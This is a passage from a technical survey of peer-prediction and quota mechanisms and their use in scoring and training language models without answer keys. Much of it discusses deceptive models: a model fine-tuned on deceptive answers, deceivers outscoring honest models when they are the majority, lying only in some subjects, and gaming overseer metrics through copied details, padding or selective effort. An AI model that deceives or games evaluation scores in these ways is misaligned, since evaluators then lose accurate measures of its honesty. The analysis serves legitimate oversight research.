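Suppose two people vote on many separate issues, and each may prefer either side strongly or weakly. If the organiser asks about one issue at a time and gives more weight to strong preferences, everybody claims to care strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein instead require each voter to report each preference as often as she would be expected to hold it. If strong and weak preferences are equally common, she can claim to care strongly on only half the issues, and she does best by choosing the ones that matter most to her.

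The same method works for a lenient grader who wants every student to pass but cares more about passing good essays than bad ones. The school expects half the essays to deserve a pass, so it requires her to pass exactly half. If she finds 53 good essays among 100, she has to fail three of them. She gains nothing by failing a fourth, because she would then have to pass a bad essay in its place.

More generally, the quota works if the agent cannot gain by rearranging her honest reports among the tasks. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that this holds for any efficient decision rule, meaning that no other rule could make some people better off without making others worse off on average. The agent then has reason to misreport only if her judgements don't match the quota.

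Her report on each essay now depends on her view of the whole batch. Such batch-dependent strategies threatened the guarantees in peer prediction, but here the school requires them. However, a grader who doesn't care which students pass can meet the quota without reading anything, by choosing half the essays at random.

With two equally likely types of essay and an even number *K* of tasks, the forced misreports make up an average share of

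(number of ways to choose K/2 tasks from K) / 2^(K+1).

In a batch of four, the grader finds exactly two good essays with probability 6/16 and can report honestly. She has to misreport one essay with probability 8/16 and two with probability 2/16. On average, she misreports 0.75 of the four essays, or 18.75%.

| Tasks in the batch | Average share of forced misreports |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.75% |
| 10 | 12.3% |
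| 100 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |

### When one misreport leads to another

Jackson and Sonnenschein stated that agents would misreport as few tasks as the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel found that this is true for two types but can fail for three or more (*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, 2022).

Suppose a grader has to use "low", "middle" and "high" once each, but judges three essays to be low, low and middle. She could call the second low essay "high" and misreport only one essay. If she strongly dislikes giving a low essay the top mark, she may prefer to call it "middle" and the middling essay "high", which misreports two. Ball and colleagues prove that with *n* types (here, three grades), the agent misreports at most *n* − 1 times as many tasks as the quota requires, so the share of misreports still approaches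 zero in large batches.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, turn this into a limit for finite batches. With one agent, *n* types and *K* independent tasks, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(n − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

With 100 tasks and two types, the limit is 5%, close to the 4% in the table. With five types, it rises to 40%, and the school would need 6,400 tasks to bring the limit back to 5%.

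### When the quota does not fit the batch

A larger batch doesn't help if the quota is wrong. If 60% of essays deserve a pass but the school allows only 50% to pass, the grader has to wrongly fail at least 10% of the essays in a batch of any size. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the long-run error is at most *n* − 1 times the distance between the quota and the true distribution of types, and that no other mechanism of this kind can guarantee a smaller error.

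Two obvious fixes let the grader manipulate the result in new ways. If the school allows anything from 50% to 60% passes, a lenient grader always passes 60%. If the school instead estimates the quota from a sample of essays whose marks don't count, she passes too many of those to get a higher quota for the rest. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, without payments, no mechanism can accurately implement the same decision rule across a whole range of distributions, unless the rule already gives the agent what she wants most in every case.

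Tasks that depend on one another cause a similar problem. Suppose a class is equally likely to have had a good teacher or a bad one, and every essay deserves a pass if the teacher was good but none does if the teacher was bad. The quota of one half is right on average, but the grader always has to mark half the essays wrongly, however large the class is. Large batches reduce the error only if chance differences between tasks cancel out.

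When several agents report, a quota can reduce how much each relies on guesses about the others. An agent may not know her opponent's preferences, but she knows how often he has to use each report. This benefit disappears if she also knows which report he will use on each task. In an example adapted from Ball and Kattwinkel, two people compete for three items. Each item goes to whoever reports the higher value, and each person has to use "low", "middle" and "high" once. The first person values the items at 3, 4 and 5, and knows that the second will report "middle", "high" and "low". If she is honest, she wins only the third item, worth 5. If she reports "high", "low" and "middle", she wins the first and third, worth 8 in total.

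All these results also assume that the agent sees the whole batch before reporting. If tasks arrive one at a time, she may hold back the reports she values until later. Ball and Kattwinkel construct a case with *m* types in which an agent cares about the decision only when she has one particular type. On all other tasks, she uses up the reports she doesn't want, and however patient she is, at least a share 1 − 2/m of decisions are wrong, or 80% with ten types. If every rearrangement of her reports that changes decisions would make her strictly worse off, the error vanishes as she becomes more patient, but possibly arbitrarily slowly.

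## Scoring language models by how well their answers predict each other

Quotas and matching payments need a short list of possible reports. A language model usually answers a hard question with several paragraphs, and two such answers almost never match word for word. But language models can assign a probability to any text, so one model can measure how much better it predicts a second model's answer after reading a third model's answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this measurement to rank and train models when nobody can check their answers.

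### A source, a target and an expert

Their method adapts a mechanism from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). For example, three people watch the same political debate. Two of them, the *source* and the *target*, each report who won. The third, the *expert*, predicts the target's report before and after hearing the source's.

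The mechanism uses the logarithmic scoring rule, a strictly proper rule that scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the expert first gives a 50% chance that the target will name Ann as the winner, then raises it to 80% when the source names Ann. The source has improved the expert's score by ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47 if the target names Ann, but lowered it by 0.92 if the target names the other candidate.

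The expert earns the sum of both scores and therefore predicts honestly. The source's reward rises with the expert's second score, so the source does best by giving the expert honest information. The target earns nothing, but the operator assigns the source and target roles at random after both participants have reported.

Schoenebeck and Yu also subtract three times the expert's first score from the source's pay. The source cannot influence that score, so the subtraction doesn't change its incentives. With the subtraction, the three payments add up to twice the information that the source's and target's reports carry about each other, beyond what the expert already knew. By the data processing inequality, honest reports maximise this total.

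All of this works with a single question because the expert's first prediction replaces the penalty tasks. An expert who reads the question can also allow for its usual answer, which helps on the map platform, where "yes" is right for 90% of one kind of question and 10% of the other. The table shows how much the source is expected to improve the expert's score if the expert knows how the users behave.

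| What the users do | Expert recognises the kind of question | Expert cannot tell the kinds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Source gives the usual answer, target is honest | 0 | 0.120 |
| Both give the usual answer | 0 | 0.693 |

An expert who recognises the kind of item learns nothing from the usual answer for that kind, but one who doesn't will reward that answer more than honest ones, as happened when penalty tasks were pooled. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that a learning program could replace the expert, but warn that it needs access to the items themselves. If two viewers agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, a program that has only their ratings cannot learn how their opinions are related.

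### Language models as the expert

In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) pay a reviewer according to how well her review helps a language model predict another review of the same item. The model replaces the prior knowledge that the original peer-prediction method needed, because it has learned from its training text roughly how reviews are related. If its predictions are accurate enough, careful and honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium. On papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's.

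Two reviews can also predict each other because both repeat the paper's abstract. A second version of the mechanism shows the model the abstract before either prediction, so that repeating it doesn't raise the score. This is the conditional mutual information from the peer-grading case, except that the operator supplies the low-effort signal instead of asking reviewers to report it. Before the predictions, a language model also rewrites every review in a uniform style.

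Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the same idea into a metric called GEM. It averages the following quantity over a dataset:

log Pr[reference review | candidate's review] − log Pr[reference review]

The average estimates Shannon's mutual information. GEM takes its probabilities from a language model rather than from the reports, so its accuracy depends on that model.

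On about 180 student reviews, GEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades, or 0.48 with an abstract included. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when asked to grade the reviews directly, but its scores were easier to inflate. Replacing human reviews of conference papers with reviews that another model had written from the abstracts alone raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.72 standard deviations, and lowered the scores from the version of GEM that allows for the abstract by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's scores but not GEM's.

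GEM needs reference reviews that contain original human observations. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reviews, GEM might rank GPT-4o highest. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) instead asks a model whether two answers share a source.

### How the scores work

Qiu and colleagues apply the method to models that answer questions. They call these models *participants* and score each question in three steps:

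1. Every participant answers the question.
2. For each pair of answers, an expert model computes the log-probability of the target's answer with and without the source's answer.
3. The source receives the difference, added up over all targets and experts.

In symbols, participant *s* receives

S(s) = Σ ( log Pr[A(t) | A(s)] − log Pr[A(t)] ),

where A(s) and A(t) are the two answers and the sum runs over targets *t* and experts. The answers include the participants' written reasoning, which makes up most of the text and therefore most of the score.

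Both this score and the theorems behind it apply to one question at a time. The researchers use multiple questions in two ways. They average a participant's scores over many questions, and they include three other questions, with the source's and target's answers, in the expert's instructions. These examples help the expert learn how the two participants' answers are related, but they could also let it extract information from a source that is always wrong in the same way. Correlated agreement has the same weakness when it estimates its score matrix from the reports.

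In conference slides, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a problem from a 1982 SAT, the US college admissions test. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The correct answer is four, though the obvious one is three. Somebody who knows the correct answer can guess that others will say three, while those who say three won't expect anyone to say four. Better-informed people can therefore predict less-informed people, but not the other way round.

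The score itself does not have this asymmetry when the expert's probabilities are correct. Each difference then equals

log( Pr[A(s), A(t)] / (Pr[A(s)] · Pr[A(t)]) ),

which stays the same if the source and target trade places. With two participants, both would get the same score on every question, even if one of them was lying. Any difference between them must come from the expert's errors or from details of the implementation. For instance, the first version of the algorithm also lets each answer predict itself, which would favour long and unusual answers. The proofs leave these pairs out.

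### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how everybody's honest answers are distributed and related. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher score.

The theorem claims the same for the experts, but its proof covers only the participants, and the claim is false for experts. An expert earns the most when every participant gives the same stock answer, because it can then predict each answer with certainty. Schoenebeck and Yu's factor of three prevents this from raising the total payment, but Qiu and colleagues drop it to make the scores more stable. Their experiments are unaffected because they never train the experts on these payments. The problem would matter if developers trained experts this way, which Qiu and colleagues suggest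 as a safeguard in case even weak models become untrustworthy.

The second theorem lets beliefs differ, as long as everyone's prior is an independent draw from one population. It assumes a limit I₀ on how strongly two participants' answers can be associated and a limit L₀ on how far two priors can disagree, both measured on a logarithmic scale. With probability at least 1 − δ, no one can gain more than ε by being dishonest alone if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

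(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers.

If everybody always gives each option in a four-option question at least a 1% chance, the two limits can add up to about 9.1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the same limits give more than seven million of each. One step in the proof also has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise these numbers. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't support their results.

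A participant earns nothing for reporting something that no one else knows, because the report does not help the expert predict anyone. A large, diverse pool is also meant to solve this problem, since a participant in it can never be sure that it alone has a piece of information. Diversity should also make collusion harder, but the slides call these two remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

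### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, taken from existing tests of mathematics, science, law, reading and general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues turned all of them into open-ended questions and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without answer keys. Four copies of the original model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The researchers formed 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the less accurate model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

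This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, even when that model had 7 billion parameters. A model far too small to solve most of the problems can therefore provide a useful training signal. However, three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so the experiment mainly tests whether the expert can favour an honest majority.

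*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models using determinant mutual information over a batch of tasks. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have three small models solve a maths problem in turn, each seeing the earlier solutions, and treat the last solution as the reference. The first two models then train on their own solutions, with more weight on those that help less to predict the reference.

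Accuracy on three sets of maths problems rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training does not explain the gains. It is still unclear why this weighting helps, because by itself it would reinforce the least helpful solutions most. Some of the improvement may come from the last model, which trains on the reference and changes from round to round.

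### Do weaker experts work better?

Qiu and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the scores separated honest from deceptive participants better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. They tested experts with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion. In each test, the participants were copies of one model, instructed either to answer honestly or to deceive convincingly. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas direct judging did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

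The paper explains this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak juror relies on it and can be greatly helped or harmed, depending on whether it is honest.

The trend also appeared when the participants came from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But two tables in the appendix make the trend less clear. The first gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

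| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The juror comparison explains why a stronger expert's scores might become uninformative, but not why they would favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can explain only part of the shortfall. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.80. This type of comparison also cannot make a positive relationship negative.

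The second table shows how often an honest copy of a participant scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same participant. Results are given for each expert across six participant models, and guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 70% | 54–80% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 73% | 67–80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72% | 58–79% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58% | 44–70% |
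| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 66–81% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62% | 53–67% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has the highest average, and the other 7-billion-parameter model is 12 points behind, so size is not a reliable guide to choosing an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on questions with known answers, so someone still has to check some answers.

### When half or more of the participants deceive

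Suppose an expert knows nothing about a question with four options and gives each a 25% chance. After reading one participant's answer, it gives a 70% chance that another participant chose the same option and 10% to each of the others. A match then adds ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03 points, and a mismatch costs 0.92. If all honest participants choose the correct option and all deceivers choose the same wrong one, four participants receive these totals:

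| Deceivers among the four | Each honest participant | Each deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | −2.75 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 1.14 |

This expert rewards whichever group is larger. Real experts know something about the questions, and deceivers may tell different lies, so the paper tested all three mixtures with copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the 0.36-billion-parameter SmolLM as the expert, the honest participants still scored higher than two deceivers, but the results with three were mixed.

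The paper also measured how a participant's own score would change if it alone switched to deception. With SmolLM as the expert, a participant scored higher overall by staying honest in all three mixtures. Equilibrium depends on this comparison. But the training method picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers from the group, so it depends on how participants rank against one another. Training can therefore favour deceivers' answers even if no deceiver gains by deceiving.

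### What the average rewards

If honest answers scored highest on every question, they would also score highest on average. The paper's results by subject suggest that they may not. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These correlations are based on averages, apparently for three models in each subject, so they do not directly show whether lying raises the score on a particular question.

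Suppose deceptive answers do score higher in some subjects. Honest answers earn 1 point more than deceptive ones on 80% of the questions and 0.5 points less on the other 20%. A model that is always honest then beats one that always deceives by an average of 0.70 points, so the score appears to reward honesty. But a model that deceives only on the 20% beats the constant deceiver by 0.80. A model can identify the subject by reading the question, as the map platform's users could.

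An average also gives more weight to subjects with larger score differences. The formula adds the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, so a long derivation can change the score far more than a one-line fact. If a typical mathematics question changed the score by 20 points and a general-knowledge question by 2, a model would lose little by neglecting general knowledge, unless the evaluator rescaled the scores.

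Training avoids the averaging because it compares answers to the same question. But in a subject where the expert prefers wrong answers, training would teach the model to give them. Accuracy over all 85 subjects could still rise if this happened in some of them, so the overall recovery does not rule it out.

Exam questions may also make such methods look better than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train models without labels or with labels only for easy questions. It argues that the usual test sets are too convenient, because nothing in them stands out to a model more than truth does, the training examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. None of the methods tested performed reliably well on datasets built to lack each of these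 properties. Qiu and colleagues' method is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but a program can check the answer to every question in their set.

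## Asking whether two answers share a source

To compute Qiu and colleagues' score, an evaluator needs the expert's probability for every word of an answer, which some commercial services do not provide. Zachary Robertson and Sanmi Koyejo avoid this requirement in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* by showing a language model, the *overseer*, two responses and asking only whether both could come from the same source. They call the resulting score *TVD-MI*, for total variation distance mutual information.

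### Matched and shuffled pairs

Suppose two models each summarise the same set of news articles. The evaluator takes three steps:

1. The evaluator shows the overseer 100 matched pairs, each containing both models' summaries of one article.
2. The evaluator shows the overseer 100 shuffled pairs, each containing summaries of two different articles.
3. The score is the share of matched pairs that the overseer calls "same source" (the true-positive rate) minus the share of shuffled pairs that it calls "same source" (the false-positive rate).

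If the overseer says "same source" for 80% of matched pairs and 30% of shuffled pairs, the score is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The shuffled pairs serve as penalty tasks. If both models answer every article with "This article reports an important development", matched and shuffled pairs look alike and the score is zero. The score is also zero if the overseer says "same source" every time.

On average, the score is at most the total variation distance between matched and shuffled pairs, which is what honest labellers earn under correlated agreement. In the photograph example, the best overseer would score 0.40, the same as the honest labellers. TVD-MI is therefore correlated agreement with a language model in place of the score matrix, so it can handle texts that are too varied to list in a table.

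Robertson and Koyejo treat the overseer as a player too. Each model's reward is the sum of its scores with the other models, and the overseer's reward is the sum of all the models' rewards. The overseer therefore maximizes its reward by distinguishing matched pairs from shuffled ones as well as possible. In their experiments, however, the overseer follows a fixed prompt.

### Why removing information does not pay

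By the data processing inequality, a model cannot raise the total variation distance between matched and shuffled pairs by garbling its own answer. Anyone who can tell the pairs apart after the garbling could do at least as well with the original answers, by first garbling them in the same way. If the overseer always finds the best rule for telling them apart, no model can gain by garbling its answer.

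Real overseers make mistakes, and some alterations could help them, such as moving the names in a summary to the first line. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show that if the expected score is within ε of the true dependence both before and after an alteration, the alteration can raise the score by at most 2ε. This limit is useful only if ε is small for alterations the overseer has never seen.

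*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that a worker who reverses every yes-or-no answer loses nothing when the overseer adapts perfectly, as under correlated agreement with an estimated matrix. The worker loses only if the overseer commits to its rule beforehand.

### How much dependence a sample can certify

A cautious evaluator may want a *certified* amount of dependence, meaning a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence whatever the distribution of responses. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, written with Karl Stratos, proved that for Shannon's measure no such bound from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. Robertson and Koyejo extend the result to other measures, for estimators that use only how often each pair of responses occurs. Their proof has four steps, in which *k* is a whole number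 that sets the confidence:

1. Rank all possible pairs of responses by how common they are. Keep the kN² most common and replace the rest with kN² equally rare pairs.
2. In a sample of N pairs, the chance that any of the rarer pairs appears twice is at most 1/(2k), under the original distribution and under the substitute.
3. If none appears twice, the sample looks the same under both distributions, so an estimator that is safe for the substitute must be just as cautious with the original.
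4. The substitute has only M = 2kN² possible pairs, which limits how strongly the two responses can depend on each other.

If the bound has confidence 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k the certified amount is at most ln M for Shannon's measure and 1 − 1/M for total variation. With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, M is 40 million, so the Shannon limit is 17.5 nats, or about 25 bits. Two copies of the same paragraph may share more than that. Raising the limit to 100 nats would take about 8 × 10²⁰ pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the limit for total variation is already within 0.00000003 of its maximum of 1.

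An estimator may be unable to reach a high ceiling. If every response is a unique text, the counts are the same whether or not the responses are related, so an estimator that uses only counts cannot certify any dependence by either measure. TVD-MI can work with such responses because the overseer reads them. Once the evaluator has fixed the overseer and its prompt, the two rates are ordinary proportions. If the rates are 80% on 1,000 matched pairs and 30% on 1,000 shuffled pairs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the dependence is at least about 0.47.

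### Tests on ten datasets

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their hypotheses and tested them on two datasets of German–English translation, seven of summaries and one of reviews of ICLR papers. GPT-4o-mini answered each item in about 30 ways, under instructions to be faithful, change only the style, distort the content or make little effort. The same model also served as the overseer and as a quality judge that picked the better of two responses.

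The gap between the average scores of good-faith and problematic responses ranged from 1.8 standard deviations for peer reviews to 7.2 for summaries of Reddit stories. A judge that did not see the source text reached a gap of 0.5 on only four of the ten datasets and preferred the problematic responses on three. With the source text, the judge passed 0.5 on nine datasets and did better than TVD-MI on two.

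The researchers also measured how often a pair of faithful responses to an item scored higher than a pair with one problematic response. Guessing would give 0.5. TVD-MI achieved 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries but only 0.54 on peer reviews. The judge had the source text, and its verdicts were averaged over many comparisons. It achieved about 0.65 to 0.74 on translations and summaries and 0.48 on peer reviews.

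The researchers added this measure after registration, when they also expanded the study from three datasets to ten and merged four response categories into two. One registered prediction was that detection would decline steadily as responses became shorter relative to their sources, but TVD-MI did best when the source was about 11 times as long as the response.

They then tried four surface changes to the responses on one dataset, the Reddit stories. The table shows detection accuracy by the same measure.

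| Change to the responses | TVD-MI | Judge with source text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Altered capital letters | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Added formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Added padding | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Inserted markers at regular intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 |

TVD-MI stayed above 0.70 throughout, while a judge without the source text was close to guessing. But TVD-MI started ahead of the judge with the source text. On average, the four changes reduced TVD-MI's performance by 0.041 and that judge's by 0.043, so most of TVD-MI's lead under attack existed beforehand. All four changes also raised the average TVD-MI score, by 0.03 to 0.11, although they added nothing useful to the responses.

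### Shared content that helps nobody

The guarantee covers a model that processes only its own signal. Suppose instead that two models copy an article's first sentence into otherwise careless summaries. The overseer can recognise every matched pair and reject every shuffled one, which gives the maximum score of 1. Two careful summaries in different words may earn less, so capping scores at 1 does not prevent a wrong ranking. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could add as much source-specific detail as possible, whether useful or not, but they did not test such attacks.

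Whether the guarantee applies depends on what counts as the model's signal. If the signal is a finished, honest summary, the guarantee does not apply, because adding the copied sentence goes beyond processing that signal. If the signal is the whole article, the guarantee applies, but "honest reporting" then means submitting the whole article. The theory does not imply in either case that the most useful summary gets the highest score.

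The average scores by type of response suggest that this problem can arise without any attack:

| Response | News summaries | Reviews of ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.901 |
| Written by people | 0.636 | 0.818 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Altered facts or results | 0.371 | 0.893 |

TVD-MI clearly separates good news summaries from bad ones. But the generated reviews all follow a template that begins with a summary of the paper, which is probably enough to identify it, so lazy reviews and reviews that misreport the results score nearly as high as faithful ones, and higher than human ones. The quality judge also gave the human reviews the lowest scores.

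Xu and colleagues tested TVD-MI on seven other sets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the overseer. In 30 tests, no manipulation, such as rephrasing or adding filler, significantly raised its score. Four language models that judged quality directly failed between 18 and 26 of these tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 itself failed 20.

However, TVD-MI failed 15 of 37 tests in which the researchers made responses worse. On four of six datasets, it did not significantly penalise responses written from only an abstract, an opening paragraph or the question itself. On two of three sets of peer reviews, reversing the reviewer's verdict made no significant difference to the score. *Measuring Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson, 2026) presents rewarding overlap rather than frequent opinions as a strength of the score. The same property can let a reviewer recommend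 the wrong decision without penalty, as long as the overseer can still recognise the paper.

Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the reference response into separate claims. The overseer decides whether the candidate response supports each claim, and the score subtracts the candidate's support for claims about other items. This version missed only 3 of the 37 tests and still resisted all 30 manipulations. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.04 to 0.29 for the original and 0.21 to 0.63 for the quality judges. The researchers used a fixed list of changes, so a model trained against the score might still find others that work.

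### Easy and hard shuffles

How well the overseer can tell matched pairs from shuffled ones also depends on the other items in the batch. Suppose the articles cover ten equally common topics. If two lazy models name only the topic, the overseer says "same source" for every matched pair and for the 10% of shuffled pairs that share a topic. If two careful models describe the events, the overseer says "same source" for 95% of their matched pairs and for 10% of the shuffled pairs that share a topic.

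| What both models write | Shuffled pairs from all articles | Shuffled pairs from the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Careful summaries | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Only the topic | 0.90 | 0 |

When the articles vary in topic, careful work adds almost nothing to the score. Drawing the shuffled pairs from the same topic restores the reward for careful work, just as the map platform could remove the payment for usual answers by using penalty tasks of the same kind. Xu and colleagues do this when a dataset comes with topics or classes, but the method requires the evaluator to know which differences the models can detect.

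Effort also adds little to the score when an article is very easy or very hard to identify from its summaries. If an article contains an unusual name, mentioning that name is enough to identify the source. Two honest summaries of a routine weather report, on the other hand, may be indistinguishable from summaries of another day's report. A model that recognises both kinds of article can save its effort for those in between.

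### Comparing a model with itself

A language model can answer the same item many times, so an evaluator may not need a second model at all. Robertson's *Mutual Evaluation* gives a payment that uses repeated runs of one model:

1. The evaluator runs the model twice on the same item. If the answers do not match, the payment is −1.
2. If they match, the evaluator runs the model on new items until an answer matches the first one. The payment is the number of new items minus one.

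Suppose a model marks essays from the balanced batch and is right 80% of the time, independently on each run. Its two marks for the same essay match with probability 0.68, and when they do, it takes two new essays on average to find the same mark again. The expected payment is 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 = 0.36, and the procedure takes 3.36 runs on average. A model that passes everything always matches at once and earns zero.

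Robertson proves that the average payment equals a measure of how much the answers reveal about the item, and that garbling the answers cannot raise the payment. But answers that reveal only an item's length also earn payment. A model that passes long essays and fails short ones gives each essay the same mark on every run. If half the essays are long, it earns 1.00, nearly three times as much as the model that judges their quality. The proof also assumes that the model does not adapt its answers to earlier runs.

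### Separating models from items

Since some items make shared sources easier to recognise, a model's average depends on which items it answered. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, tries to separate the two. He first averages each model's pairwise scores with all the others on one item, then fits

score of model *i* on item *j* ≈ θ(i) − b(j),

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Standard item response theory starts from the same difference but passes it through an S-shaped curve to obtain the probability of a correct answer. The "identity link" leaves out the curve.

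If the formula is right, the gap between two models is the same on every item. Suppose one model scores 0.6 and 0.3 on two items, and another scores 0.4 and 0.1. The gap is 0.2 both times, so the formula fits exactly. If the second model scored −0.1 on the second item, the gap there would be 0.4, a deviation of 0.2. The median deviation was between 0.08 and 0.15 on the medical summaries, literary translations and peer reviews from the earlier study.

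Robertson found that transforming the scores with the usual logistic curve made these deviations three to seven times as large. Part of the increase is due to the change of units, since the transformation at least doubles every difference between scores. When he used each model to predict held-out medical-summary scores, the typical error was 0.121 without a curve and 0.123 with the logistic one. The simpler formula works, but these results give little reason to think the curve does harm.

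In practice, the evaluator can leave gaps in the table of scores. On the medical summaries, using 33% of the scores raised the prediction error from 0.111 to 0.117, and the resulting ranking of the 30 response strategies had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on all the scores. This may save less than two-thirds of the work, because if one comparison counts towards both models' scores, filling in a random third of the table still requires about 56% of the comparisons.

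When Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the overseer, the new strategy rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with the original ones, and the new estimates of item difficulty had a correlation of 0.69 with the originals. The average scores separated faithful from problematic strategies well for medical summaries (0.97, where guessing gives 0.5) and translations (0.94), but much less well for peer reviews (0.65).

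"Ability" here means how recognisable a model's responses are, and "difficulty" means how hard it is to recognise that responses share an item. Neither measures correctness. A model that copies identifying details into every answer would appear to have high ability, and an article with an unusual name would appear easy even if every summary of it were wrong.

A single ability figure can also obscure selective behaviour. If a model normally scores 0.6 but makes no effort on a tenth of the items and scores 0.1 on them, its estimated ability falls by only 0.05. Comparing each neglected item with an ordinary item and another model gives a deviation of 0.5. But in all three datasets, about one deviation in twenty was already around that size or larger, so the evaluator would need to find the same drop across several related items.

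## Training language models on agreement

Most of the scores so far rate existing answers. Training a model on such a score makes its answers agree more, but they may not become more accurate. Researchers published two ways of training on agreement in 2025. In one, a model labels a batch of claims so that the labels are consistent with one another. In the other, a model receives a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

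### Labels that predict one another

A *pretrained* language model has only learned to predict text, but in the process it acquires concepts such as correct arithmetic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to draw out such concepts without any correct labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), takes a batch of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score

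U = α · Σ log Pr[label i | claim i, all other labelled claims] − contradictions.

The model supplies the probabilities itself by predicting each claim's label from the other claims and their labels. The sum is called *mutual predictability* and is high when a single concept explains all the labels. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, for instance that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true. The weight α starts at 50.

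A small example in the paper has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules allow only four of the 16 possible labellings. Of these, the two that treat both topics alike score higher on mutual predictability, and the model's understanding of "harmless" then favours the one that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless. Peer prediction cannot distinguish these two labellings from reports alone, because swapping all the labels leaves the agreement unchanged.

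Large batches have too many labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, strongly preferring unlabelled ones that a rule connects to a labelled claim.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model considers most likely, then tries to repair any contradictions by choosing the best-scoring pair of labels that the rules allow.
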